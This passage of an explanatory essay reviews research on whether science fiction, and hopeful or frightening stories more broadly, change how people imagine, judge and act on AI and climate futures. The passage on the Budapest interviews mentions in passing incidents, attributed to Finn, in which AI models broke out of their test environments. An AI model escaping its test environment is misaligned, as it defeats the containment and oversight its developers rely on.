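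On this account, a successful warning looks like a bad prediction, so a critic who judges stories by their accuracy will underrate the most useful ones. Brin also thinks the worry Orwell aroused drives people "far more effectively than any vague glowing promise of a better world". There is some sense in this, since people who want quite different societies can agree that they do not want to live under Big Brother, whereas Karnofsky could not find a utopia that most of his respondents loved.

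Brin concedes that nobody can prove whether these works made a difference. The theory is also too easy to defend, because its supporters can credit the warning if the disaster does not happen and say people failed to listen if it does. *Can Science Fiction Save Us?* (2016), a post on the blog Auxiliary Memory, gives an example of a warning that did not prevent what it described. The blogger read John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar* in 1968 and was horrified by the world it predicted for 2010, with terrorism everywhere and regular news of mass killings by disturbed individuals. The blogger did not want to grow up to live in that future but ended up living in it.

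According to the same post, Brunner gave readers no idea how to live so as to bring about something better. Brin (2016) partly agrees in *Sci fi warnings and optimism calling*, telling readers to listen to warnings so they can discuss solutions with ambitious people, and to avoid mere gloom. His example is *WarGames*, a film that alarmed Ronald Reagan into ordering officials to review computer security. A cinema audience frightened by a rogue AI has no such officials to direct.

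A warning also has to identify the right danger. Orwell's telescreen, which watches people in their homes, resembles real devices closely enough that readers can recognise such a device and object to it. The *Terminator* films fail to identify the right danger because, as Javorsky complained, they leave people watching for malice. Even an accurate warning gives little guidance about what to aim for, because there are many ways to avoid Orwell's Oceania and some of them are also bad.

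### The sci-fi alibi

A frightening story can make a real worry easier to dismiss. The media scholar Jenny Kitzinger calls this the "sci-fi alibi". Officials explain away public concern about a new technology as the effect of films, when people are concerned for other reasons.

Hughes and Kitzinger begin *Science fiction fears?* with headlines such as "Beware Frankenstein foods" and note how much such references trouble policy makers. The research came from a British project on stem cells, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology. Its discussion groups put together a "typical" news bulletin from television pictures and then criticised it, as Hughes, Kitzinger and Murdock explain in *Media Discourses and Framing of Risk*. The researchers found that when people talked about risk, they used science fiction mainly as a metaphor or as shorthand, and most did not think the films showed what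 was likely to happen.

Someone who objects to "Frankenstein food" may want to know who tested the crop and who will pay if it fails. An official who replies that Frankenstein is only a story answers neither question. Similarly, a nurse who calls her hospital's monitoring software "Big Brother" may be complaining that it counts her toilet breaks.

Some of the people who call for more realistic stories also give fiction too much weight. The scholars in the study by Chubb and colleagues were confident that the public thinks of the Terminator when it hears about AI, but Chubb and colleagues did not ask the public. One scholar said that human-level AI was "more of a question for science fiction" than anything people could realistically expect. This reverses the error Yudkowsky describes, since appearing in a film makes a danger neither more nor less likely. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people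 may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble a film plot.

### Many small influences

Max Harms defends fiction for its influence and doesn't claim that it predicts anything. In an essay published on the discussion site LessWrong the day his novel *Red Heart* came out, he argues that most of this influence comes from "countless small nudges" that are hard to trace. He grew up reading *Dune* and now spends his days thinking about superintelligence. Several people who work on AI safety have told him that his earlier novel *Crystal Society* alerted them to the risks.

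His best-known example is Yudkowsky's own novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, published free online, which retells the story with a Harry who reasons like a scientist. Harms names three AI researchers, including Neel Nanda, who have cited it as central to their decision to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. A commenter on the essay recalls that people at a 2014 reunion of a group that teaches reasoning skills looked for a question that would split the room in half, and the first that worked was whether they were there because of that book.

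Harms gives several reasons why fiction might succeed where an argument would fail. Readers will finish a 300-page thriller in a weekend but seldom finish a technical report half as long. They are also less defensive toward a character's opinions than toward an essayist's. A novelist can also stipulate that an AI wants power, so readers consider the consequences without first arguing about whether it does.

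Much of this evidence comes from people who were already interested. It leaves out those who read the same books and went into unrelated work, because they do not comment on essays about AI safety. Harms admits that his temperament might explain both his love of *Dune* and his choice of career, and that for every person who credits a story with their choice of field, several chose theirs for other reasons. His own brother-in-law watched a spy series and planned to become a federal agent, but went into technology because that was where the jobs were.

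A small influence can still matter in a small field. If a novel had 100,000 readers and persuaded one in 10,000 of them to work on AI safety, it would add ten people. That could be a large addition to a research group, though too small to show up in an opinion poll.

Harms accepts that most of the qualities that make fiction persuasive also help it spread mistakes. He once told an important stranger at a party that Disney did not own Disney World, a claim he had read in a science fiction novel and remembered as a surprising fact. He therefore wants writers to point out where they are unsure, and to let readers think about a question before the plot settles it. This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that a novelist cannot say "I don't know".

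It also helps if readers go on from the novel to nonfiction. One person who replied to the essay became concerned about AI safety mainly because of Harms's *Crystal* trilogy, which explained a few important concepts. That person then read Nick Bostrom.

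## Whether stories change what people imagine and expect of AI

Max Harms's examples come from people who can name the novel that changed their minds, which most people could not do. Vicsek and Pinter studied how people use science fiction when they think about the future of AI, and one student in Budapest told them, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Researchers can use interviews like these to trace where someone's picture of the future comes from, but they need surveys and experiments to learn whether that picture changes anyone's opinion. The effects measured so far have mostly been smaller than either the sponsors or the critics of AI fiction expect.

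### Sixty students in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23, half between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. The researchers left out science and engineering students and anyone working in IT because they wanted people without expert knowledge. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction. Each student imagined a bad future with AI and robots and a good one, without having to say whether either was likely. In a separate part of the interview, the students said what they expected.

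Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said that it had not influenced them, but seven of them brought it up anyway. The students used it mostly to picture a bad future. One described everything in flames, a civil war against robots, a robot dictatorship and small groups of survivors, then added that this was probably from a film whose title he had forgotten. About a third used a well-known title as shorthand and assumed that the interviewer knew the story.

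The students' descriptions of good futures were short and general. One student said that health care and education would be much better and every country more secure. The most common theme was ease in everyday life. Only a few students gave explicit examples of a good future from science fiction. They named *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, but not *Star Trek*, which Diamandis holds up as the model. These are strange choices, since *Star Wars* is about a war, *Elysium* is about a space station where the rich live in comfort above a ruined Earth, and *Her* is about a lonely man who falls in love with an AI that leaves him. Some students borrowed from the pleasant opening scenes of films, before anything goes wrong.

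People can describe bad futures with AI in vivid, connected detail but good ones only vaguely, a difference Vicsek and Pinter call the "AI futures imagination gap". They attribute it to films, which have given people plots and characters for disaster but very few for success. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. One said it has more potential for drama than a world where everyone is satisfied.

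The supply of films may not be the whole explanation, because harm is often easier to describe than its absence, whatever people have been watching. A robot shooting someone is easy to picture, but a well-run hospital looks much like an ordinary one. Karnofsky had plenty of written utopias to consider and still could not find one that most people loved. The students had all grown up with much the same Hollywood films, so their interviews cannot separate the two explanations. A researcher could test this by interviewing people who know many hopeful stories about AI, to see whether the gap is smaller for them. The use of film titles as shorthand also complicates the comparison, because a student who names a film borrows its detail without having to imagine any.

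The gap did not make the students pessimistic. They placed the worst futures 100 to 200 years away and thought them unlikely to happen as the films show, but they thought household robots were achievable. Of the 60 students, two considered science fiction highly realistic, six considered it entirely unrealistic, and most of the others thought it exaggerated a real problem. These answers do not fit well with Diamandis's worry that people who see only bad futures will not want to live in the future. The interviews support a different worry, that people expect a merely convenient future and never ask for more. One student wanted positive utopias for this reason, complaining that "we're not developing technology for a future we want".

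A few students found the films so negative that they came to think better of AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. A cheerful trailer could presumably backfire too, making viewers more suspicious of AI if they learn that Google backed the contest behind it.

In the first wave, in 2021–22, many students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, which they did not regard as real AI, and they often relied mainly on films to think about AI's future. By the second wave, in 2024–25, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. Students now relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines. Students in the first wave had often assumed that AI could not be truly creative, but hardly anyone in the second wave thought so. Some took a fluent chatbot as a sign that the films had been right, while others felt that using one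 showed how exaggerated the films were. Experience with AI was less helpful for imagining good futures. Students could extrapolate from a tool they knew, but they often ended up describing a slightly more comfortable version of the present.

The second wave involved different students, so the interviews do not show that any individual changed their mind. A sample of sixty people from one city also cannot show how common the gap is among Hungarians, let alone among voters elsewhere. Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge this, and add that young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than others and have probably seen more dystopias than older people. None of the students mentioned a Hungarian work, which makes it more likely that the pattern would appear in other countries where people watch Hollywood films. The last interviews took place in February 2025, well before AI models broke out of their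 test environments in the incidents Finn described, so students today might not put dangerous AI a hundred years away.

### Surveys of people who watch science fiction

Communication researchers have two main theories of how films might affect opinion. According to cultivation theory, which George Gerbner developed in the 1970s, people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. A later version applies the idea to single genres, so someone who watches a lot of science fiction would come to see robots as the genre portrays them. The other theory is about narrative transportation, the experience of becoming lost in a story. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued in 2000 that people in this state are easier to persuade, partly because they are too absorbed to argue with what the story implies.

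If cultivation worked in a simple way, people who watched the most science fiction would have clearly different opinions of AI from everyone else. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) looked for such a difference in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, using a representative sample of 1,936 American adults. In March 2020 they asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Almost half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computer", while 13% mentioned a danger, 11% science fiction and 9% a benefit. *The Terminator* was the film people named most often, as the scholars interviewed by Chubb and colleagues would have expected, but only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named it or its murderous computer network, Skynet. Five named *Star Trek*.

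This is consistent with the Budapest interviews. The Americans typed a word or a short phrase, whereas the Hungarians had up to an hour and were asked to imagine the worst. People may remember a film but draw on it only when asked about disaster.

Brewer and colleagues also measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. After allowing for age, education, politics and other differences, they found that each step up a four-step scale of science fiction viewing was associated with 0.04 points more support, too little to distinguish from chance. When they questioned 1,205 of the same people again about six months later, viewing did not predict how opinions had changed either. Following technology news did, and people who followed it nearly every day had moved about 0.3 points further towards support than people who rarely did.

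Watching science fiction mattered more in combination with other habits. Among regular followers of technology news, predicted support was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who rarely watched any. Among science fiction fans, predicted support was 2.65 for those who rarely talked about technology and 1.77 for those who talked about it often. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI at the time, helped fans to see the menacing films as exaggerated. Talking about technology may have had the opposite effect, because people enjoy discussing murderous computers more than helpful ones. Brewer and colleagues did not ask which films people had watched or what they said about them, so this is a guess. The combinations of habits explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's opinions.

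Viewing was more clearly connected with opinion in a February 2024 survey that asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that do not exist: mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet habitable). People rated their support for each technology from 0 to 4, and the likelihood that anyone would develop it from 0 to 3. The table shows how many points their answers rose with each one-point increase in viewing, absorption or news-following, all measured from 0 to 3.

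| Answer | Watching science fiction | Absorption in it | Following science news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for mind uploading | 0.31 | not significant | 0.42 |
| Support for terraforming | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Belief that mind uploading is likely | not significant | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Belief that terraforming is likely | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The figures for viewing include any part of the connection that absorption accounts for. Other things being equal, someone who watched science fiction nearly every day would score about 0.9 points higher on support for mind uploading than someone who hardly watched any. Yet films and series about uploading are often frightening. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a man keeps copied minds imprisoned as servants. If such stories did cause the support, they did so by making the technology vivid and interesting rather than by making it look safe.

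To measure absorption, the researchers asked people how immersed they felt, but they asked only those who watched science fiction at least a few times a month and gave everyone else a zero. The absorption score therefore partly reflects how often people watched, and it would probably have shown some connection with opinion even if absorption made no difference.

A more basic problem is that none of these figures shows what causes what. Films may make people keener on mind uploading, people who already like the idea may seek out films about it, or a taste for novelty may lead to both. The researchers controlled for age, sex, education, income, religion and politics, but not directly for enthusiasm about technology, which is the most obvious reason somebody might both watch *Black Mirror* and want to upload their mind. Brewer and colleagues' second round of questions helps somewhat, because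 an opinion formed in September cannot explain what someone was watching in March. But fans could still differ from other people in some way that changes their opinions over time.

Separating cause from effect is even harder when a survey compares one belief with another. In a nationwide survey with 1,222 responses, people's beliefs about AI in entertainment were correlated with their beliefs about real AI. Films might have influenced what people believe about real AI, but a viewer who already thinks that real machines could soon become conscious will also find a conscious machine on screen more believable.

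Reviews of this research have reached quite different conclusions. *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024) concludes from nine studies that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI and hold back its adoption. However, its search terms included phrases such as "impact of negative stereotypes", which favours research that assumes an impact, and it cites work that found no simple effect. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), which reviews research published in English up to 2025, describes the effect on ordinary people as complex and strongly dependent on context. Pintér also co-wrote the Budapest study, so the review and that study are not independent. Still, fans of the same genre in the American panel moved in opposite directions depending on their other habits, which fits Pintér's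 description much better than it fits a general rise in fear.

### Experiments with labels, articles and a film

An experiment can show cause and effect. If a researcher randomly chooses who sees a film, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including how much they liked technology beforehand.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether science fiction affects public opinion of autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using film clichés to scare the public. In a survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, described in Good Authority, Young and Carpenter tested whether that phrase changed people's answers. They also asked which science fiction films people had seen, putting this question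 to half the sample before the questions about the weapons and to the other half afterwards. Neither the label nor the reminder of films made a significant difference overall. Carpenter had reached the same conclusion about the label in earlier work, arguing that campaigners were channelling a fear people already had. The result gives little support to officials who blame science fiction for public fear of these weapons.

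The people who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than everyone else, especially if the questions about films came first. Young and Carpenter randomized only the order of the questions, not how many films anyone had watched, so the fans may have had other reasons for their opposition. But being reminded of the films did affect them, which suggests that they connect the films with the weapons in a way that most people do not. These fans leaned against a new technology, whereas the heavy viewers in the 2024 survey leaned towards two, so a taste for science fiction does not seem to make people simply hopeful or fearful.

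Articles about AI have had more effect than labels when they were long enough. In an experiment published in 2021, a single sentence about AI's benefits or dangers barely changed support for developing it. Support was 58% among people who read neither sentence, 59% among those who read about the benefits and 55% among those who read about the dangers. In May 2024 other researchers tested mock news articles of about 400 words on some 3,000 American adults. One group read about AI's benefits for jobs, health care, safety and education, another about its risks in the same areas, and a third read only a definition of AI.

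On a seven-point scale, the hopeful article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points and the warning article lowered it by 0.67. The warning also increased support for federal regulation and reduced trust in science, while the hopeful article had no measurable effect on either. If stories work like these articles, one frightening film could cancel out two or three hopeful ones. But the researchers measured opinions straight after the reading, when any effect is likely to be strongest. They also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but couldn't apply that test to the third group, which had no article, so the groups were not perfectly matched.

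Some critics of AI stories worry less about hope and fear than about machines being described as people. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions affect readers' opinions. Between January and May 2026, American volunteers read several pages of real articles about either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers prepared two versions of the articles, one that described AI in human terms and one that didn't. For example, the first stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think", and the second that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The researchers then compared opinions on 13 measures, such as who is to blame when AI does harm and whether it will replace doctors. On 12 of them, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the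 two versions, and on the other it was unclear.

Of the 815 people whose answers Hou and colleagues analysed, 97 had read about catastrophic dangers from AI instead. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The evidence that their view of AI's effect on society had changed was extremely strong, as the researchers calculated that the answers were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not. This figure measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The articles did not change readers' overall view of whether AI will replace human work, and it was unclear whether they changed views about losing control of AI, although such warnings often discuss it.

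Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own answers from before the reading, not with those of people who had read something else. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which could explain part of the change in the answers. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

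Javorsky and Beguš both worry that fiction leads people to look for a character in a machine. The experiment is somewhat reassuring about words such as "think" in an article someone reads once, but it is less relevant to a film, where the audience may grow fond of a robot over an hour and a half.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested a film of this sort on 56 students. They randomly assigned 29 to watch *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which a retired jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about a man who says he is building a time machine. It has no robots, but the students found it equally absorbing.

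The robot film gave students a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do. On a five-point scale, those who saw it scored a full point higher than the others on statements such as being able to name several chores the robot could help with. The difference was almost as large about two weeks later. But they were not noticeably more willing to use such a robot. Their average willingness was 0.16 points higher, with a margin of error of about half a point, and this had changed little two weeks later.

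Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that science fiction can lead to greater acceptance. They argue that the film made the idea of a robot clearer, that students with a clearer idea felt robots fitted better with their own values, and that students who felt this were more willing to use one. Random assignment supports only the first step. The other two are correlations and, like the surveys, don't show which factor causes the other. The last step is also nearly a repetition, because a student who says that care robots are in line with her principles has almost said that she would use one.

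Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer picture may attract some people and put others off, so that the two effects cancel out. This is plausible, since a student who had never thought about care robots might learn from *Robot & Frank* that one could cook her grandfather's dinner, but also that he might come to prefer its company to hers. With so few students, the study could also have missed a small effect on willingness.

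They also describe research suggesting that a story's setting matters. Readers often use facts from fiction to answer questions about the real world, as Harms did with Disney World, but they rely less on those facts when the setting is fantastic than when it is familiar. People might therefore learn more from a novel about AI in an ordinary hospital than from one about a galactic civilisation, but they would also pick up its mistakes more easily.

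### A trial of hopeful fiction

None of these researchers gave people a hopeful story about a society with advanced AI and compared them with people who had not seen it. The closest is a small experiment with *Robot & Frank*, a gentle film about one old man and his robot, not about how a country might govern such machines. The rest of the evidence bearing on hopeful fiction comes from nonfiction articles.

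Researchers have already run similar trials with dystopias. *It’s the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it, as many had assumed they would. The method, which combined passages from a book with clips from its film, would suit hopeful stories just as well. A good trial would assign people by lot to one of five groups:

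- a hopeful story about a society with advanced AI;
- a critical utopia about an equally good society with advanced AI;
- a frightening story about AI;
- a hopeful story with no AI in it;
- a factual article about the institutions in the first story.

The fourth group would show whether any cheerful story has the same effect by putting people in a good mood. The fifth would show whether a plot adds anything to the effect of the information alone. The study should use several stories or articles for each group, so that researchers can distinguish the effect of hopeful fiction from the effect of one particularly good film.

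Afterwards, participants would describe a good future with AI in their own words. Raters who did not know each participant's group would count the institutions, drawbacks and disagreements in each description, leaving out anything copied from the story. In a separate question, participants would estimate how likely such a future is, to distinguish what they imagine from what they expect, as Vicsek and Pinter did. The researchers should repeat both questions three months later, because an effect that fades within a week is unlikely to help a society choose its future.

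With groups of 400, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually called a small effect. With groups the size of those in the *Robot & Frank* experiment, they could reliably detect only a difference nearly four times as large. At the $16.50 Hou and colleagues paid each participant, paying 2,000 people for a session would cost $33,000. That is less than 1% of the money in the Future Vision XPRIZE, whose organisers already have fifty selected films and trailers to test.

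Diamandis should expect people in the first group to describe a good future in more detail and to think it more likely. Levitas and Moylan would probably care more about whether the second group noticed more drawbacks and disagreements without losing hope. The Budapest interviews and the robot film both suggest that people's descriptions would improve while their estimates of how likely a good future is would stay much the same. If those estimates rose, Diamandis would count it as a success, but Yudkowsky would call it generalising from fictional evidence.

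## Whether picturing a good society makes people act

A viewer who leaves a film thinking that a good future with AI is likely might join a campaign for it, or might decide that no campaign is needed. Polak allowed for either response by distinguishing trust in progress from the belief that people can influence it. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, mostly by asking people to imagine an ideal society or a greener future and then asking what they intend to do. The results depend a good deal on whether people can see a role for themselves in that future.

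### Imagining an ideal society

In 2018, Fernando and colleagues set out to measure the three functions of utopia that Levitas had described (compensation, criticism and change). They began with questionnaires in the United States and Britain. People who often thought about ideal societies were more willing to act for social change, but they were also keener on daydreaming and escape. An active imagination could explain both findings.

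The researchers then ran an experiment with 201 Americans. Three groups wrote about their own idea of the best possible society, while a fourth went straight to the questions. The writers were more willing to act, for example by volunteering, donating or talking to friends about the need for change. They averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale, against 4.34 in the fourth group. They were also less satisfied with their present society (2.61 against 3.18) and no more inclined to escapism. The difference in willingness was about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest but worthwhile for an exercise that took a few minutes.

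The fourth group had written nothing, so perhaps any writing task would have had the same effect. In another experiment with 197 people, the comparison groups wrote about an ordinary day or about society as it is. Those who imagined an ideal society were again more willing to act and more critical.

These results are surprising given research by the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen. In *Future thought and behaviour change* (Oettingen, 2012), she disputes the advice in popular self-help books and argues that positive thinking can reduce effort and success. In four experiments reported in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011), people who indulged in pleasant fantasies had less energy afterwards, on physical and behavioural measures, than people whose fantasies were negative, neutral or doubtful. Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2019), in *From Feeling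 Good to Doing Good*, explain that such fantasies help people feel happy and accomplished but make them less likely to get what they want. For example, a student who pictures herself with a degree enjoys some of the satisfaction in advance, so she has less reason to study.

Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting. The student first pictures the degree and then considers what stands in her way, such as the evenings she spends on her phone. The order matters because she needs the goal in mind before she can see the phone as an obstacle to it, and one she can do something about. Contrasting also makes effort depend on expectations, so people who think they can succeed commit to the goal, while those who doubt it tend to let it go.

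Fernando and colleagues tested this idea in their last experiment. One group described an ideal society and then the present one, another described them in reverse order, and a third described only the ideal. As Oettingen would predict, those who began with the present were no more willing to act than people who had not imagined a utopia at all. But those who described the ideal and then the present were no more willing to act than those who described only the ideal, whereas under Oettingen's theory, describing only the ideal should have had little effect.

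The researchers suggest that people who think about an ideal society also think of the present one without being prompted. This is plausible, because it is hard to write that nobody sleeps on the street without thinking of the people who do. But each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit from contrasting the two. Kashima and Fernando agree in *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* that the idea needs more testing.

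Some utopian novelists had already put the contrast between the good society and the present into their plots. Near the end of *Looking Backward*, Bellamy's narrator dreams that he is back in the Boston of 1887 and now finds its poverty unbearable. After each visit to Mattapoisett, Piercy's Connie returns to a locked ward. Viewers of a three-minute trailer set entirely in the happy future have to make the comparison themselves.

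People in these experiments also described societies they had invented themselves, which they were almost certain to like, but they may not like one invented by a novelist or film-maker.

### A green city and a technological one

In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues asked two groups to imagine a city. The first read three sentences about an ecologically friendly future city. It runs on clean energy, its people live alongside plants and animals and look after their habitats, and there is "just enough to share so that nobody lives in poverty". The second read three sentences about a technologically advanced city with immense energy sources and no material limits. Computers, robots and appliances there "fulfil almost every possible human need and desire", and everyone has access to wealth. Both groups then wrote a few sentences about life in their city. A third group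 described an ordinary day in their own lives.

The first study had 124 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They rated how much they would like to live in the city and how strongly they felt like changing the world. They also received a one-dollar bonus, which they could keep or divide among four charities, including the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation.

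The three groups did not differ significantly in their motivation to change society. But among people who read about the green city, those who liked it more were more motivated, with an effect size of 0.89, which psychologists call large. They were also more likely to give to the Sierra Club. The published coefficients imply that each extra point of liking roughly doubled the odds of a donation. Among people who read about the technological city, liking made no clear difference to motivation (effect size 0.26) or to donations.

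The researchers assigned the cities at random, but they could not control how much each participant liked the city she read about. Someone who already cared about conservation would probably have liked the green city, and would probably have given to the Sierra Club whichever city she had read about. The first study is therefore weak evidence that picturing either city changed anyone.

The second study repeated the three tasks with 288 new participants and different questions. Participants said how likely they were to take each of ten environmental actions over the next year, such as signing a petition, and how hard they tried to improve the environment, the economy and their own quality of life. The two groups that imagined a city also said how much ordinary people could help bring it about. The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

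| Measure | Green city | Technological city | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation to change society (first study) | 5.13 | 5.08 | 4.73 |
| Environmental intentions | 4.05 | 3.27 | 3.35 |
| Striving for the environment | 5.00 | 4.69 | 4.46 |
| Striving for the economy | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.09 |
| Striving for quality of life | 4.38 | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| Belief that ordinary people can help | 5.12 | 4.43 | not asked |
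| Liking for the city | 5.54 | 4.25 | not asked |

This is better evidence, because the groups differed in their environmental intentions before any adjustment for liking. Picturing the green city raised those intentions by 0.7 points compared with picturing an ordinary day, while picturing the technological city barely changed them. The task explained about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The difference in environmental striving between the green and technological groups (5.00 against 4.69) was not statistically significant, though Kashima and Fernando credit the green city with raising striving.

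The comparison was not quite fair to the technological city. People who had just written about clean energy were naturally more willing to sign an environmental petition, and there was little reason to expect writing about robots to have the same effect. The researchers included the questions about the economy partly because the technological city might affect those answers, but it made no significant difference there either. They admit that they may still have missed actions it does motivate, and suggest offering people a chance to donate to a student space organisation or to research on cultured meat.

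### Why people might wait for technology

Fernando and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to participative efficacy, the belief that ordinary people's contributions can help bring about a change. People can hold this belief without expecting to succeed. A marcher may think a campaign will probably fail and still believe that her presence strengthens it. The concept suits utopias because nobody has ever achieved one and few people expect to live in one.

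In the second study, people thought ordinary citizens could do more to bring about the green city than the technological one, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. *More Than Idyll Speculation* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) offers two reasons. The first is that the technological city may look like where society is already heading, because research in several countries has found that many people expect societies to become more competent and technologically advanced over time, but also less warm and less moral. The second is that people are likely to think experts will build the technological city, whereas the green city requires a change of course and people already know some of the work involved.

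Even so, people may not regard a technological utopia as inevitable. They may expect the robots to arrive but doubt that everyone will be rich. The difficulty for campaigners is that people could be dissatisfied with the way AI is going and still not see what they could do about it.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than that for the difference in intentions. People who thought ordinary citizens could help strove harder for the environment, particularly if they liked the city they had read about. But the researchers measured this belief rather than assigning it, and it was linked at least as strongly to striving for the economy. The belief may partly reflect an energetic temperament.

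Warmth is a rival explanation. In the first study, participants thought the green city would be friendlier and happier, even after the researchers controlled for how much they liked it. They rated the technological city as less warm than their ordinary lives. Earlier research by Bain and colleagues, described in the 2019 review, compared many imagined futures and found that people were most consistently willing to support changes that would make society more caring and moral. If warmth is what matters, a writer could make a city full of robots more motivating by making its inhabitants kind, but would also need to give them something to do if participation matters.

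The two descriptions happened to differ in this respect. People in the green city take care of the habitats around them, whereas in the technological city the machines do everything and people enjoy the results. The experiment therefore varied what people do, as well as whether the city was ecological or technological. Emrys's watershed networks are full of sensors and algorithms, but residents spend much of their time reading the data, arguing and voting. A three-sentence description of them might have produced quite different answers. "The Gifted", in which an AI quietly looks after a town, is much closer to the technological city.

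### Stories about the climate

The people in these experiments read a paragraph rather than a story. Most of the evidence on stories concerns climate fiction, which its admirers often claim will help to solve climate change. In Literary Hub's *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction*, the literary scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson notes that "this is an empirical claim", unlike many arguments about literature.

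*Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) tested how two short stories about climate affected American readers. One was Paolo Bacigalupi's dystopian "The Tamarisk Hunter", and the other was Helen Simpson's realist "In-Flight Entertainment". The study included people who were concerned or cautious about global warming and left out those at the extremes. A comparison group read a story by David Foster Wallace. According to Literary Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, the two climate stories had similar effects, small to medium. Readers worried more about harm to themselves and to future generations, and gave the problem a higher priority.

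When the researchers questioned the same people a month later, the differences were no longer statistically significant. A small effect may have remained undetected, and Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* suggests that a novel, or repeated exposure to many stories, might have a longer influence. That is a reasonable hope, but it also suggests that one film about AI is unlikely to do much on its own. Neither story was hopeful, so the experiment can't show whether hopeful stories work better than frightening ones.

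In *Can you picture it?*, Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024) directly compared bright and dark visions of the future. They gave each of 382 Americans one of four blog posts. Two were about 240 words long, one describing a bright 2040 and the other a dark one. A longer post combined both, and the fourth was about handwashing. In the bright version, people have together banned burning fossil fuels and given animals and rivers legal protection. In the dark one, they have failed to act, and floods and disease have spread.

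None of the climate posts significantly changed what people intended to do. Average intentions were 4.20 after the dark post, 3.78 after the bright one and 3.65 after the one about handwashing, again on a seven-point scale. The bright post did not make it easier for readers to imagine a good future, although that was supposed to be its strength. Its readers argued with it in their minds about as much as readers of the dark post did, and more than readers of the handwashing post did, though there is little to dispute in advice on handwashing.

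The bright post raised hope, compared with the handwashing post, only among people with above-average confidence that citizens could deal with climate change together. Those with less confidence were more inclined to argue against it. So a hopeful message may be least persuasive to the people who most need it, those who think nothing can be done. A sponsor who tested a film about well-governed AI at a technology festival might get a misleadingly good result, because the audience may already be confident.

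In the experiments in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* (Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), people did more of the imagining themselves. They chose pictures to match a future in which the world either had or had not dealt with climate change, and wrote about that future for at least three minutes. In the first study, of 413 Americans, those who imagined the good future were more willing to join in climate action than those who had not imagined a future (4.01 against 3.63).

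The second study, with 440 people, added a group who thought about the current state of the climate. Imagining a good future again made people more hopeful, and hopeful people were more willing to act. But it also made them less afraid, and frightened people were more willing to act too, so the overall effect was close to zero. The group that thought about the present averaged 3.93 for willingness to act, compared with 3.62 for those who imagined the good future and 3.96 for those who imagined the bad one. Some of the benefit in the first study may therefore have come simply from thinking about the climate for five minutes.

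Malecki predicted in *The impact of Dystopian and Utopian Climate Fiction on Emotions and Attitudes* that only fiction combining hope and fear would make readers more willing to act, but the prediction failed. The team tested hopeful, frightening and mixed fiction on 2,268 people in India and the United States, using Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future*, according to Mongabay India's *How hope and fear in climate fiction impact climate action intentions* (2025). Malecki, Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues (2024) report in *The role of hope and fear in the impact of climate fiction* that the frightening version strengthened Americans' intentions to act more than the mixed version did. In India, the mixed version had an indirect effect, through the hope and fear it aroused.

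In most of these comparisons, fear did at least as well as hope, and the warning article about AI likewise moved readers further than the hopeful one. But fear may still be a poor thing to rely on. Schneider-Mayerson (2018), in *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, surveyed people who had read climate novels and found that many came away with intensely negative feelings, which could eventually put them off the subject. He also concluded that raising awareness is only as useful as the advice people have heard about what works; a frightened reader who has heard only about recycling, for example, will probably recycle.

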